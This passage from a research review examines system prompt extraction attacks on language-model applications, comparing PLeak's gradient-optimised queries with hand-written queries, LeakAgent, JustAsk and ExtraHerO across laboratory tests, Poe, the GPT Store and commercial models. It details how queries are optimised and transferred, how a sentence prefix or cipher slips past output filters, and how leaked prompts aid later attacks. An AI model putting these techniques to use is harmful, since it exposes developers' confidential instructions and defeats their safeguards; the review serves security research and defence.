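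They tested this on longer prompts, averaging 190 tokens, which contain a passage and questions about it. As the step grew from 50 tokens to 200, both exact and substring matches became rarer. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of step size, because the larger steps also left the search with fewer examples. At each stage, the formula leaves out any shadow prompt shorter than the target, so a step of 200 removes many of these prompts at the first stage.

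Under the same rule, an ordinary shadow prompt of 77 tokens is included in the loss when the target is 30 or 60 tokens long, but drops out when the target reaches 90. If the software follows the formula exactly, the prompt's last 17 tokens never enter the loss. By the later stages, only the longest shadow prompts still shape the query. PLeak's stated aim is to make the model repeat each shadow prompt in full, but it therefore also relies on the model to keep copying past the point for which the search optimised.

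The computation required also grows with the length of the prompt. A 77-token prompt needs three stages of 30 tokens. A 4,000-token prompt would need 80 stages even at 50 tokens each, and every test would run the model on a far longer input. The longest prompts in Hui and colleagues' main experiments average about a twentieth of that length.

Query length also matters. On the 190-token prompts, with the OPT model, going from 8 query tokens to 10 raised exact matches from 43% to 90%, but going from 16 to 18 gained little. In a separate test, a random starting query did better than a handwritten request. Yet the queries that Hui and colleagues list for their attack on Poe, the application platform, are almost entirely readable English, and parts of them resemble the spell-checking request that Perez and Ribeiro wrote by hand in 2022. This suggests that those queries began as handwritten text,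 which makes it harder to say how much of their success came from the optimisation.

### Assembling the prompt from several replies

A reply may contain the whole system prompt with other text around it, or it may diverge from the prompt partway through. PLeak therefore uses several optimised queries. The attacker sends each one to the application, finds the sentences that each pair of replies shares, and takes the longest shared text as the system prompt.

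Suppose three queries get these replies from Basil:

- Reply A starts with "Sure! My instructions are:" and then gives all three sentences of the prompt.
- Reply B gives all three sentences and then offers to suggest a recipe.
- Reply C gives the first two sentences and then an invented rule about being polite.

Replies A and B share three sentences, while C shares only two with either. The longest shared text is the exact system prompt, without the greeting, the offer or the invented rule. Alone, A and B would each count as a substring match but not as an exact match. On Poe, using four queries instead of one raised exact matches by 26 percentage points and substring matches by only 12, which is consistent with this example. Some of the gain must also come from having more attempts.

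(The published pseudocode pairs each reply with itself as well as with the others. Taken literally, that would make the longest "shared" text a complete reply every time. It is presumably a slip, since the paper's description speaks of the text common to two replies.)

Zhang and colleagues also used agreement between replies, but their trained model used it to choose one whole reply. PLeak only needs to compare strings, and it can remove a stray greeting that their method would keep, but it loses any sentence that appears in only one reply. If reply B had left out the rule about other shops, the reconstructed prompt would have left it out too, even though reply A had it.

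Two replies can also agree on text that isn't in the system prompt. If both open with the same greeting, it will end up in the result. Hui and colleagues also found that grammatical mistakes in the original prompts had been corrected in some of their reconstructions. If two replies make the same correction, the result will include a sentence the developer never wrote.

The attacker can also ask for the prompt in an altered form that they know how to reverse, much as Zhang and colleagues asked for translations. This can get the prompt past a filter that looks for the original sentences.

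### How much of the prompt has to be in the target?

Before PLeak, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) optimised queries for prompt extraction in a small experiment, though the paper is mostly about jailbreaking. Its method uses gradients but writes the query from left to right, one token at a time. It selects each token based on how much the token raises the probability of the target and how naturally it follows the words already chosen. The resulting query is usually readable, unlike the strings that GCG produces.

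For the extraction experiment, Zhu and colleagues took role descriptions from a public collection and began each with the same warning to the model never to share its instructions. They optimised a query on 25 of these prompts and tested it on 25 others. The target was only the first 16 tokens of each prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored above 0.7 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, so a reply could pass with a good part of the prompt missing or changed.

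The optimised queries succeeded 95.6% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 2% on both for a plain request for the previous instructions. The 2% is a weak baseline because it comes from one fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues' set of handwritten queries and paraphrases recovered most prompts from the same version of Vicuna-13B, though those queries had no warning to overcome.

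Zhu and colleagues also tried a 64-token target and found no significant difference. The warning shared by their prompts may explain why 16 tokens were enough, even though PLeak lengthens its target step by step. In the examples the paper prints, the warning is 18 words long, so the first 16 tokens of those prompts are identical. With the short target, the search only had to find a query that made the model print this fixed opening. The model then copied the rest by itself, including the parts that differed between prompts. Real applications don't share an opening like this, and an attacker who knew of one would already know part of the hidden prompt.

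A few months before PLeak appeared, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of the experiment in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. They drew the same distinction, noting that Zhu and colleagues' attack had a fixed target, and instead made each system prompt its own target. They used GCG to optimise queries over batches of 16 system prompts, then tested the queries on prompts they had held back. They also told the model never to reveal its instructions, as in the earlier experiment.

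The best query scored 90% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Others scored between 40% and 82%, depending on the model and which tokens the search could use. Each score is the average share of the target text reproduced over 50 replies to the query, not the proportion of prompts recovered in full.

In the queries that the search found, Geiping and colleagues noticed words for position, such as "first", and terms that programmers use for headers and printed records. Queries made only of English words did worse than the standard ones, as did queries without programming vocabulary. But queries made entirely of punctuation and other non-alphabetic characters did slightly better, so a query can evidently make a model repeat its prompt even if it means nothing to a human reader.

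| | Zhu and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues | Hui and colleagues (PLeak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | First 16 or 64 tokens | Whole system prompt | First tokens, then longer targets |
| Prompts used in the search | 25 | Batches of 16 | 16 by default |
| How the search builds the query | Left to right, aiming for readable text | GCG | One position at a time, in repeated rounds |
| Measure of success | ROUGE above 0.7 | Average share of text reproduced | Mainly exact and substring match |

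Geiping and colleagues showed that a search can succeed without lengthening its target in stages. Hui and colleagues got less favourable results when they adapted GCG to prompt extraction and compared it with PLeak. GCG came close to PLeak on role descriptions for some models, but it usually did far worse on prompts that contained worked examples or passages of text. Hui and colleagues attributed this to the similarity of the role descriptions, which makes it easier to find one query that works on all of them. Zhu's and Geiping's teams both used role descriptions, so the three papers may not disagree. Lengthening the target in stages seems to matter most when the system prompts are long or varied.

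The other optimised method that Hui and colleagues compare against is harder to interpret, because two unrelated methods are called AutoDAN. They cite *AutoDAN* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), which describes a genetic algorithm. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak, has a language model produce variations, and makes new ones from the most successful by exchanging sentences between them and replacing words with better-scoring synonyms. It ranks the variations by the probability that the model's reply opens agreeably, but it doesn't need gradients.

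Yet Hui and colleagues describe the method they compared PLeak with as a search that gradually lengthens the query, which fits Zhu and colleagues' method but not Liu and colleagues'. They also say they gave it a new objective from the gradient-based part of PLeak, which a genetic algorithm has no obvious use for. They may just have mixed up two papers with the same name when describing the method. Still, this leaves some doubt about which method they used, and so about whether anyone has compared PLeak with the earlier gradient-based attack on the same prompts.

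## How well did the optimised queries work, on their own model and on others?

Hui and colleagues (2024) tested PLeak in the laboratory on applications built on five open models: GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, Llama 2 and Vicuna. These models date from 2021 to 2023, and at least four have only six or seven billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well PLeak works on the models that companies use now. Researchers still use PLeak as a test attack, though. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran it against a new defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*.

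### When the attacker's model matches the target

In the main experiment, the shadow model had the same architecture as the model behind the target application, and the shadow prompts came from the same collection as the secret ones. Someone attacking Basil would rarely have such close matches, so the scores show how well the search works under nearly ideal conditions.

One of the five collections contained role descriptions, which resemble the prompts of real chatbots. Hui and colleagues built the other four from standard language-model test sets covering financial news, film reviews, passages with questions, and questions about social situations. Each system prompt in these four contained an instruction and sometimes worked examples. Average prompt lengths ranged from 23 tokens for the social questions to 190 for the passages.

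Across all 25 combinations of model and collection, PLeak recovered an average of 82% of system prompts exactly. The scores for single combinations ranged from 33% to 100%. If a reconstruction may contain extra text around the prompt, the average rises to 90%. By this substring measure, PLeak exceeded 90% in 15 of the 25 combinations. (The paper says 15 out of 20, presumably a slip, since its own table has 25.)

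The lowest exact-match score, 33%, came from Llama 2 on the social questions. But 87% of those prompts appeared in full somewhere in the reconstruction (a substring match), so PLeak's usual error was keeping extra text. Falcon shows the same pattern on role descriptions, with 60% exact matches and 97% substring matches. A person reading the output could often remove the extra text, so substring match probably better measures what an attacker learns.

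The table gives substring matches for some of the combinations. The hand-written column shows results for the better of two sets of queries, one by Perez and Ribeiro and one by Zhang and colleagues. Adapted GCG is the version that Hui and colleagues modified for prompt extraction.

| System prompts | Model | Hand-written | Adapted GCG | PLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role descriptions | OPT | 57.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
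| Role descriptions | Falcon | 25.2% | 5.5% | 96.9% |
| Role descriptions | Vicuna | 55.1% | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Film reviews | Vicuna | 58.3% | 13.4% | 81.1% |
| Financial news | Llama 2 | 11.3% | 5.3% | 92.7% |
| Passages with questions | Llama 2 | 36.3% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Social questions | Falcon | 87.9% | 72.5% | 97.5% |

PLeak had the highest score in every combination, including those not shown. The adapted GCG did surprisingly poorly, averaging 24% over all 25 combinations, compared with 23% for Zhang and colleagues' hand-written queries. GCG also uses gradients, so gradients alone were clearly not enough. PLeak's large lead over GCG must come from how it used them, and the most likely explanation is that it lengthened the target in stages.

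GCG did nearly as well as PLeak on role descriptions with OPT. Hui and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the role descriptions, which is consistent with GCG's average falling to 14% without them. But similarity can't be the whole reason, because GCG recovered only 5.5% of the same role descriptions on Falcon. Some models seem to be much harder for GCG than others even when the prompts are alike.

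### A fair test for the hand-written queries?

PLeak's advantage over hand-written queries depends heavily on the model. On OPT, the better hand-written set averaged 16% over the five collections and PLeak averaged 95%. On Vicuna, the figures were 44% and 75%. OPT and GPT-J learned only to continue text, whereas Vicuna's developers trained it further on conversations. Hand-written queries are requests, so they work best on models that tend to follow instructions.

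Perez and Ribeiro saw a similar pattern among versions of GPT-3. Their attempts to make a model print a chosen string succeeded 14% of the time on the smallest version and 59% on the newest. So PLeak's widest margins over hand-written queries tend to come from the models least like those in real products. On role descriptions with Vicuna, probably the most realistic of the 25 combinations, PLeak led by 12 percentage points.

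The hand-written queries had one advantage in the scoring. Each set contained several queries, and Hui and colleagues counted the set as successful if any of the replies matched the secret prompt. A real attacker would still have to work out which reply was right.

Zhang and colleagues' queries recovered none of OPT's role descriptions by exact match but 58% by substring match, because the model often printed the whole prompt with other text around it. Exact match counts these outputs as failures, though they hardly are, and so makes PLeak's advantage over those queries look much larger than substring match does.

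Those queries come from *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets* (Zhang and Ippolito, 2023), an early version of Zhang and colleagues' study. It used only five queries, without the paraphrases that the researchers added later. On a test that required an exact copy of every sentence, they recovered 51% of prompts from Vicuna-13B, 50% from GPT-3.5 and 60% from GPT-4. For role descriptions alone, the figures were 67%, 59% and 72%.

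The 67% for Vicuna-13B is not far from the 55% that Hui and colleagues measured when they ran the same queries on Vicuna with similar role descriptions, so their rerun looks fair. Five plain requests, with no optimisation, also extracted most role descriptions from GPT-4, a far more capable model than any in PLeak's laboratory tests.

### Which settings mattered

Hui and colleagues also varied PLeak's settings one at a time, and query length had one of the largest effects. On the long passages with OPT, lengthening the query from 8 tokens to 10 more than doubled exact matches, to 90%. The default of 16 tokens reached 99% in the main experiment. A very short query presumably leaves the search too few token combinations that work on every shadow prompt.

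Eight shadow prompts seem to have been enough, and an attacker can easily collect that many. The security company Trend Micro used far more when it ran PLeak on several newer Llama models, with 300 to 600 system prompts in each batch. With 600 prompts of up to 200 tokens, even a model with three billion parameters needed close to 60 gigabytes of graphics memory. Judging by PLeak's own tests, most of those prompts may have been unnecessary, although a larger and more varied set could help when the target's prompt is unlike the attacker's examples.

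Smaller steps in the lengthening target also helped, but the results for short prompts are hard to explain under the rule that drops any shadow prompt shorter than the current target. For the social questions, the first target was 30 tokens but the prompts averaged 23, so the rule would have excluded nearly all of them before the search began. Yet PLeak recovered between 69% and 99.7% of these prompts in full, depending on the model. Perhaps one or two unusually long prompts were enough to find a good query, but it seems more likely that the software treats short prompts differently from the formula.

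The main experiment started the search from random tokens by default, which worked better than starting from a hand-written request. Random tokens alone would almost never make a model repeat its system prompt, so the laboratory scores are good evidence that the search itself finds working queries.

In the main experiment, PLeak recovered 99% of role descriptions in full from Llama 2. It recovered 97% under beam search and 65% under sampling, so the main scores probably reflect an application that sticks to highly probable text. Chat products commonly sample, so an attacker targeting one should expect a rate closer to 65%, at least from a single attempt.

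### Other models and other kinds of prompt

An attacker who doesn't know which model Basil runs on needs a query that transfers, meaning that it works on a model or a kind of system prompt for which it was not optimised. Hui and colleagues first tested these two kinds of transfer separately. When they optimised queries on role descriptions for one model and tried them on role descriptions with another, the success rate ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the pair of models.

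Even the worst of these results is close to what PLeak achieved on some models without transfer. For example, queries optimised on Vicuna itself recovered only 67% of Vicuna's role descriptions. On this evidence, switching models reduced the attack's success surprisingly little.

The queries were less reliable when the kind of prompt changed. Those optimised on one collection of prompts had success rates from 23% to 99.6% on another. If a query relies on a feature that its shadow prompts share, it may work poorly on prompts without that feature. An attacker has a much better chance of success if they can guess what sort of text the developer has written.

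The researchers tested transfer between models on role descriptions, the collection on which even adapted GCG could succeed, so the two ranges don't show that the model matters less than the prompt. A query that easily works on all role descriptions may also easily work on several models. Transfer between models might have looked much worse on the longer passages, where GCG recovered only 1.6% of the prompts from Llama 2.

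The five models are also similar by today's standards. All are fairly small open models, and Vicuna is a version of LLaMA further trained on conversations. Trend Micro advises attackers and testers who want the highest success rate to choose a shadow model from the target's own family, which suggests that queries don't transfer equally well between all models.

Hui and colleagues also changed the model and the collection together. Their experiment on Poe was a harder test, because when they optimised the queries they knew neither the model nor what sort of prompt the developer had written.

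### Fifty applications on Poe

Hui and colleagues randomly picked 50 Poe applications whose developers had made their system prompts public, so that they could check the results. They optimised four queries on Llama 2, sent them to each application and combined the replies. To get past any filters, each query also asked the application to put a fixed prefix before every sentence of its output. They removed the prefixes afterwards.

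PLeak recovered the exact system prompt of 34 of 50 applications (68%) with four queries, and 21 (42%) with one. The best hand-written set of queries, by Zhang and Ippolito, recovered 10 (20%). The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from roughly 54% to 79%. But the gap between 34 and 10 is too large to be due to chance.

The system prompts averaged 97 tokens, with a standard deviation of 61, a little longer than the role descriptions in the laboratory. They were still very short compared with the prompts Li and colleagues collected from commercial services, some of which ran to 4,000 tokens or more. A success rate for prompts of a paragraph or so doesn't show how often the attack would copy several pages.

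Choosing applications with public prompts may also have made the task easier. Hui and colleagues attacked an application of their own with its prompt set to public and then to confidential, and PLeak performed the same. That rules out a direct effect of Poe's setting, but developers who publish their prompts may still write them differently from those who don't. Someone who publishes a prompt has no reason to add an instruction to keep it secret, whereas Yang and colleagues found such an instruction in about half of the leaked prompts they studied. The 50 applications in this test may therefore not represent those with confidential prompts well.

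### Did the gradients make the difference on Poe?

Queries optimised on Llama 2 extracted prompts from Poe applications more than three times as often as hand-written queries did, even though the researchers could not inspect the applications' models. The two attacks differed in more than their wording, so the optimisation may not account for the whole gap.

PLeak beat the best hand-written set by 48 percentage points. Sending four queries and combining the replies accounted for 26 of those points. The hand-written sets also had several queries, but Hui and colleagues did not combine the replies to those in the same way. A single PLeak query therefore beat the hand-written set by 22 points, and some of that lead must come from the altered output form.

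The prefix probably accounts for much of PLeak's score. Hui and colleagues credit it with about 50 percentage points of PLeak's substring match. With four queries, PLeak's substring score must have been at least 68%, since every exact match is also a substring match. Subtracting 50 points leaves between 18% and 50%. Zhang and Ippolito's hand-written queries scored 24% on the same measure, so without the prefix PLeak might have done anywhere from slightly worse than them to about twice as well.

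Neither hand-written set appears to have had the same help. Hui and colleagues used the original code and wording for both and describe no altered output for either. This is a pity, because Zhang and Ippolito had already tried the idea. They changed their queries to ask for a special symbol between words, or for the text in a simple cipher, and tested these versions against a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. On GPT-4, the altered queries extracted 87% of prompts, slightly more than the 82% that the plain ones had extracted with no filter. (Both figures use a looser test of shared wording than the strict one above.)

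Their results also show why one can't simply add 50 points to the hand-written score. The altered queries scored lower than the plain ones on GPT-3.5 (67% against 89%) and much lower on Vicuna-13B (30% against 73%). A weaker model may get the alteration wrong or lose track of the text it should be copying. Putting a prefix before each sentence is much easier than writing in cipher, so it should cause fewer mistakes, but nobody has measured how much it would have helped the older queries on Poe.

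It's also unclear why the prefix helped as much as it did. Some applications may have had filters, which Hui and colleagues designed the prefix to get past, but a developer who has published a prompt has little reason to filter it out of the replies. The prefix may also help by turning a request to reveal the instructions into a formatting task, which models may be more willing to do. This could also explain why Perez and Ribeiro had more success asking GPT-3 to spell-check its instructions than to print them. If this second explanation is right, the prefix should help a hand-written query in much the same way.

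The wording of the queries is another reason for caution. The ones for Poe are grammatical English sentences that resemble an existing attack, and a search from random tokens would be very unlikely to produce these, even if it were limited to English words. The queries almost certainly started with a person's words, which PLeak allows.

This would also simply explain why the queries transferred from Llama 2 to unknown models. Any model trained to follow instructions can act on an English request, whether a person or an optimiser chose the words. A string of apparently meaningless tokens that exploits some peculiarity of Llama 2 would have no such reason to work on other models. The success on Poe is therefore weak evidence that such strings transfer to commercial models.

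The optimisation may still have improved the queries, since small changes of wording can have large effects. Sending the unoptimised starting text to the same 50 applications, with the same prefix and the same method of combining replies, would have tested this. Testing Zhang and Ippolito's five queries under the same conditions would have taken 250 messages.

The laboratory experiments are better evidence for the search, because it started from random tokens and still found queries that worked on prompts it had not seen. But they don't show how much the gradients help, since Adapted GCG also uses gradients and the hand-written queries involved no search at all. Measuring that would require comparing PLeak with a version that picks its shortlist of replacement tokens at random and still tests each one on the shadow prompts. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made that kind of change to a jailbreaking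 method, the gradient-free version performed about as well as GCG, so PLeak without gradients might lose only part of its lead.

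## How do gradient-optimised queries compare with other attacks on newer models?

Hand-written queries did better than PLeak when other researchers ran both on models newer than those in PLeak's laboratory tests. The gap was very wide in one comparison, which Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran while testing their rival attack, LeakAgent. They trained LeakAgent on fewer than 90 system prompts and tested it on 58 others. On Llama 3.1 and Mistral, PLeak scored roughly 0.08 to 0.13 for similarity to the true prompt, where 1 is the maximum, while hand-written queries scored between 0.45 and 0.71.

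Nie and colleagues also attacked 12 applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. PLeak succeeded on 16% of them, hand-written queries on 75% and LeakAgent on 100%, which presumably means 2, 9 and 12 applications. With so few targets, LeakAgent's lead over the hand-written queries could easily be luck, but a gap as large as the one between PLeak and the hand-written queries would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

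Hui and colleagues had found almost the reverse on Poe, where PLeak recovered 68% of the prompts exactly and the best hand-written set recovered 20%.

### Why did PLeak do so badly?

The two studies counted success differently. Hui and colleagues required an exact copy of the prompt, whereas the people who judged the GPT Store replies did not have the original prompts and could only decide whether a reply looked like a real prompt. The looser test may have helped the hand-written queries, but it should have helped PLeak too, and PLeak's success rate was far lower. The choice of measure also cannot explain the gap on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, because both kinds of query were scored the same way on those models.

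Newer training better explains the improvement in the hand-written queries. These queries work best on models that follow instructions well, as Hui and colleagues' results for Vicuna and OPT already suggested. It is less clear why the same training would make PLeak's queries almost useless, since Llama 3.1 and Mistral evidently still reveal their prompts when asked in the right words.

PLeak may also have done poorly in this test because a rival team ran it. Researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to spend weeks tuning an old one, and PLeak depends heavily on its settings. On Poe, much of its success came from the prefix before each sentence and from combining the replies to four queries, so a rerun without these steps would test a much weaker attack.

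Trend Micro's *Exploring PLeak*, an article that also advertises the security vendor's products, offers some support for this explanation. The company optimised queries on Llama models using about 6,000 system prompts, trying many query lengths and random starting points. It then sent the queries to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and four versions of Llama 3, and reported that all ten leaked. In one example, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family, printed its whole system prompt.

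So PLeak can work on the same families of models on which Nie and colleagues found it nearly useless, but Trend Micro's test was too limited to show how often. It used only five system prompts, all written by the company's staff for the test, and one of them was a single sentence containing a secret. Each query had three attempts per model, and the staff judged the results by hand. They didn't try hand-written queries, so the test can't show whether optimised ones work better. The queries also worked better on Mistral's models than on the Llama models for which the staff had optimised them. The company called this surprising, and it fits poorly with the company's own advice to optimise on a model from the target's family.

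A more useful comparison comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*. They tested PLeak against three other attacks on four models from 2024 and 2025, using a system prompt of 1,168 tokens that they knew. Each attack had three attempts. The scores are semantic similarities, computed from embeddings of the whole texts, and the table shows the best of the three:

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
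|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon (hand-written queries) | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Output inversion | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Raccoon is a catalogue of hand-written attacks. Output inversion uses a trained model to guess the system prompt from an application's replies. In JustAsk, Zheng and colleagues' own method, an AI agent chooses what to ask.

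PLeak scores lower than the hand-written catalogue on all four models, though only slightly lower on Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate experiment on that model, a plain request for the system prompt scored 0.801, higher than any attack in the table. The evidence is thin because the whole comparison uses one system prompt, which was about six times the average length of the longest prompts in PLeak's main tests.

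These scores can't be compared with the much lower 0.08 to 0.13 that Nie and colleagues reported, because the scales are different. Text on roughly the right subject can get a fairly high score for meaning even if it recovers nothing useful. When Li and colleagues tested an output-inversion attack on GPT-4o, it scored 2.9 out of 100 on shared wording and recovered 0.3% of the structural keywords, but scored 41 for meaning. PLeak's 0.454 on GPT-4o may therefore represent very little of the prompt, though this comparison is rough because Li's team used a different embedding model from Zheng's.

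Zheng and colleagues also tried the attacks on five finished products: four coding tools and the search assistant Perplexity. PLeak averaged 0.503, Raccoon 0.606 and JustAsk 0.703. Two of the coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open source, so the extracted prompts can be checked against the real ones. On Gemini CLI, PLeak scored 0.856, almost as high as JustAsk's 0.872. On Codex CLI, PLeak scored only 0.372, while JustAsk scored 0.671. PLeak's queries might therefore work very well on one product and badly on a similar one.

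Even so, Nayan and colleagues treated PLeak and LeakAgent as the two strongest adaptive attacks when they tested their defence in 2026. Yang and colleagues also used PLeak's published queries to test a defence, but they mixed them with hand-written ones and scored the set as a whole.

### Searching without the target's gradients

PLeak needs a shadow model's gradients because it cannot access the target's. Other attacks avoid the shadow model by learning directly from the target's replies.

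LeakAgent does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of from examples of correct answers. Its attack model is an open language model that writes queries. During training, the process is roughly this:

1. The attack model writes a query.
2. The target model receives the query together with one of the known system prompts.
3. The software scores the reply by how closely it matches that prompt.
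4. Training adjusts the attack model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write queries like those with high scores.

The last step uses the attack model's gradients. The target only has to return text, so an attacker can train the attack model against a closed commercial model. The known prompts serve the same purpose as PLeak's shadow prompts, and the queries may still fail on other prompts.

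LeakAgent's score contains much less information than a gradient. It rates the query as a whole, while PLeak's gradient roughly estimates the effect of every possible change at every position. But with a score, an attacker can optimise on the model they want to attack. LeakAgent's advantage over PLeak on newer models may come as much from this as from its search method.

Mutation is a simpler approach borrowed from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until something breaks. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) applies it to prompt injection. It starts with existing attack texts, makes variations of them, and then varies the successful ones further. The resulting texts succeeded more often than the starting texts and the other methods compared. But as Nayan and colleagues point out, *PROMPTFUZZ* tests prompt injection in general, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it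 extracts prompts.

JustAsk relies on a coding agent, a language model that can plan and use software tools. The agent has 28 kinds of approach to choose from, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. Zheng and colleagues wrote these by hand, and they stay fixed. The agent only has to learn which approach works on a given target. It ranks each approach s by a formula that statisticians developed for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts:

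UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c × √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the success rate of this approach so far, nₛ is the number of attempts with it, and N is the number of attempts with all approaches. The constant c is √2. The second term is a bonus for approaches that the agent has hardly tried.

Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. Approach A succeeded in three out of six, B in one out of three, and C failed in its only attempt. Their scores are

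- A: 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38
- B: 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57
- C: 0.00 + 2.15 = 2.15

so the agent tries C again, even though it has never worked. One failure is weak evidence, and the formula makes the agent check before giving up on it. As the attempts accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the success rates matter more.

On Claude Sonnet 4, this choice helped once the agent had enough attempts. With three attempts, JustAsk scored 0.756, below the plain request, which stayed at about 0.80 however often the researchers repeated it. With five attempts, JustAsk reached 0.867, while picking approaches at random took ten attempts to reach the same score.

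### Did JustAsk really extract 41 prompts?

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and report success on all 41. The first attempt worked on 85% of the models, so the formula for choosing between approaches could not have helped on those models. Closed models took an average of 4.8 conversational turns, compared with 1.3 for models that hobbyists and small groups had adapted from open ones.

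The 100% success rate depends on a generous definition of success. The researchers didn't have the true prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if the replies to repeated and differently worded queries met a similarity threshold of 0.7. They chose that threshold after seeing the distribution of scores. The success rate falls to 73% at a threshold of 0.80 and to 46% at 0.85.

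By the paper's grading, only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. Another 12 described specific rules in detail. The other 28 gave little more than their identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

Many of those 28 may have had no hidden prompt to extract. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Developers who use it normally supply the system prompt themselves, and an open model has no secret prompt unless the company hosting it adds one. A model without one can still describe its principles consistently because it learned them in training. That would produce the vague but stable answers that most of the 41 gave.

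Another result in the same paper supports this reading. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one, however the agent asked. The researchers attribute this to training on text written by other companies' models. Whatever the cause, a model can repeat the same false answer, and a consistency test would accept it.

The results are more convincing where someone could check them. JustAsk's version of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt had a similarity of 0.89 with the one xAI had published. In another case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, acted as the agent. It printed its own 6,973-token prompt when the researchers simply asked for it, then obtained the prompts of its subagents, the specialised helpers to which it delegates work. One of these had a similarity of 0.94 with a copy that other people had recovered from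 the program's files. In controlled tests with known prompts, consistency between replies had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. Those tests show that consistency is a good guide when there is a prompt to find, but for many of the 41 models it was uncertain whether there was one.

### Gradients made of words

ExtraHerO, Li and colleagues' method, uses what the paper calls "text gradients", which are written comments rather than derivatives. The attacker has no access to the target's weights, gradients or token probabilities.

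The method starts with a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a list of tools and a required output format. It then works through the parts one at a time. One language model reads the application's reply, updates its guess at the hidden prompt and writes a note about what is still missing. A second model uses the note to write the next query.

If the target were Basil, the recipe assistant, such a note might be: "The guess includes the limit on ingredients but has no rule about competitors." Like a gradient, the note suggests a direction for the next change, but unlike PLeak's gradient, it can't be used to calculate how much a particular swap would change the loss. The note may also be wrong about what is missing, since the model that writes it has never seen the real prompt and is partly comparing the guess with a generic template.

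A third model monitors progress. It measures how many new words each round adds to the guess:

new tokens in this round's guess ÷ distinct tokens in the previous guess

If the previous guess had 200 distinct tokens and the new one adds 10, the gain is 0.05. The search stops when the gain stays below a threshold (0.15 worked best) and the notes are repetitive. If the notes are repetitive but the guess keeps gaining many new words, the method treats this as a sign that the models are hallucinating and restarts with a different approach.

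Li and colleagues compared ExtraHerO with five other attacks on GPT-4o, using 150 system prompts. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the attacks and ExtraHerO:

| Attack | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Meaning | Structural keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| RememberTheStart (hand-written) | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| Output inversion | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3 |
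| T-GPS (also uses text gradients) | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| ExtraHerO | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 |

ExtraHerO is clearly ahead on meaning and keywords, but slightly behind the hand-written attacks on wording. The attacks also differ in consistency. For direct requests, the wording score had a standard deviation of 29, much larger than its average, so a few prompts must have come out almost whole while most attempts got very little. ExtraHerO's standard deviation was 12, and it seems to produce a fair paraphrase most of the time and a close copy only rarely. A competitor who wants to imitate a product might prefer ExtraHerO's paraphrases, but someone looking for a password in the prompt would be better off with direct requests, which occasionally produce an almost exact copy.

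PLeak was not one of the five rivals, so the experiment doesn't show whether written comments work better than real gradients. Text gradients don't guarantee success either, since T-GPS also uses them and did worse than the hand-written RememberTheStart on every measure in the table. Within ExtraHerO, though, the comments accounted for most of the improvement. In a test that added the parts of the method one by one, the comments raised the score for meaning from 29 to 75, and the other parts together raised it only to 78.

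Long, structured prompts and hidden output make extraction harder in newer applications. The older attack that Li and colleagues tested recovered less faithful text from long, structured prompts. In a second experiment, they had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, then used a script to remove everything except the answer, so an attacker couldn't use a leak that appeared only in the removed text. The same attack recovered less of the prompt, with the largest drop in meaning.

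Software agents that operate a phone, browser or computer hide even more, because their output is mostly clicks and typing. Li and colleagues tested six of them by displaying the query on a web page and getting the agent to type its answer. Direct requests found none of the structural keywords in the six prompts, while ExtraHerO found between 4% and 77%. Its lowest result came from SeeAct, a web agent whose prompt contains very long tool descriptions. ExtraHerO scored 78 to 87 for matching the prompts' meaning and direct requests scored 53 to 63, so an answer can score above 50 on this measure without containing any of the keywords.

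The researchers also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with a later attack. They tried to make the GPT-4o chatbots print a set phrase, which worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one from ExtraHerO. Prompts from output inversion contained almost none of the right keywords but still raised the rate to 41%. The researchers also changed the attack's wording when they added an extracted prompt, so the new wording may account for a good part of the improvement.

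### What ordinary queries achieve on real applications

Optimisation matters less if queries that anyone can find online already work. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hand-written queries could still extract exact system prompts from large models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The strongest evidence from finished products is a survey by Yang and colleagues, who used queries from the security community's public collections on 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms.

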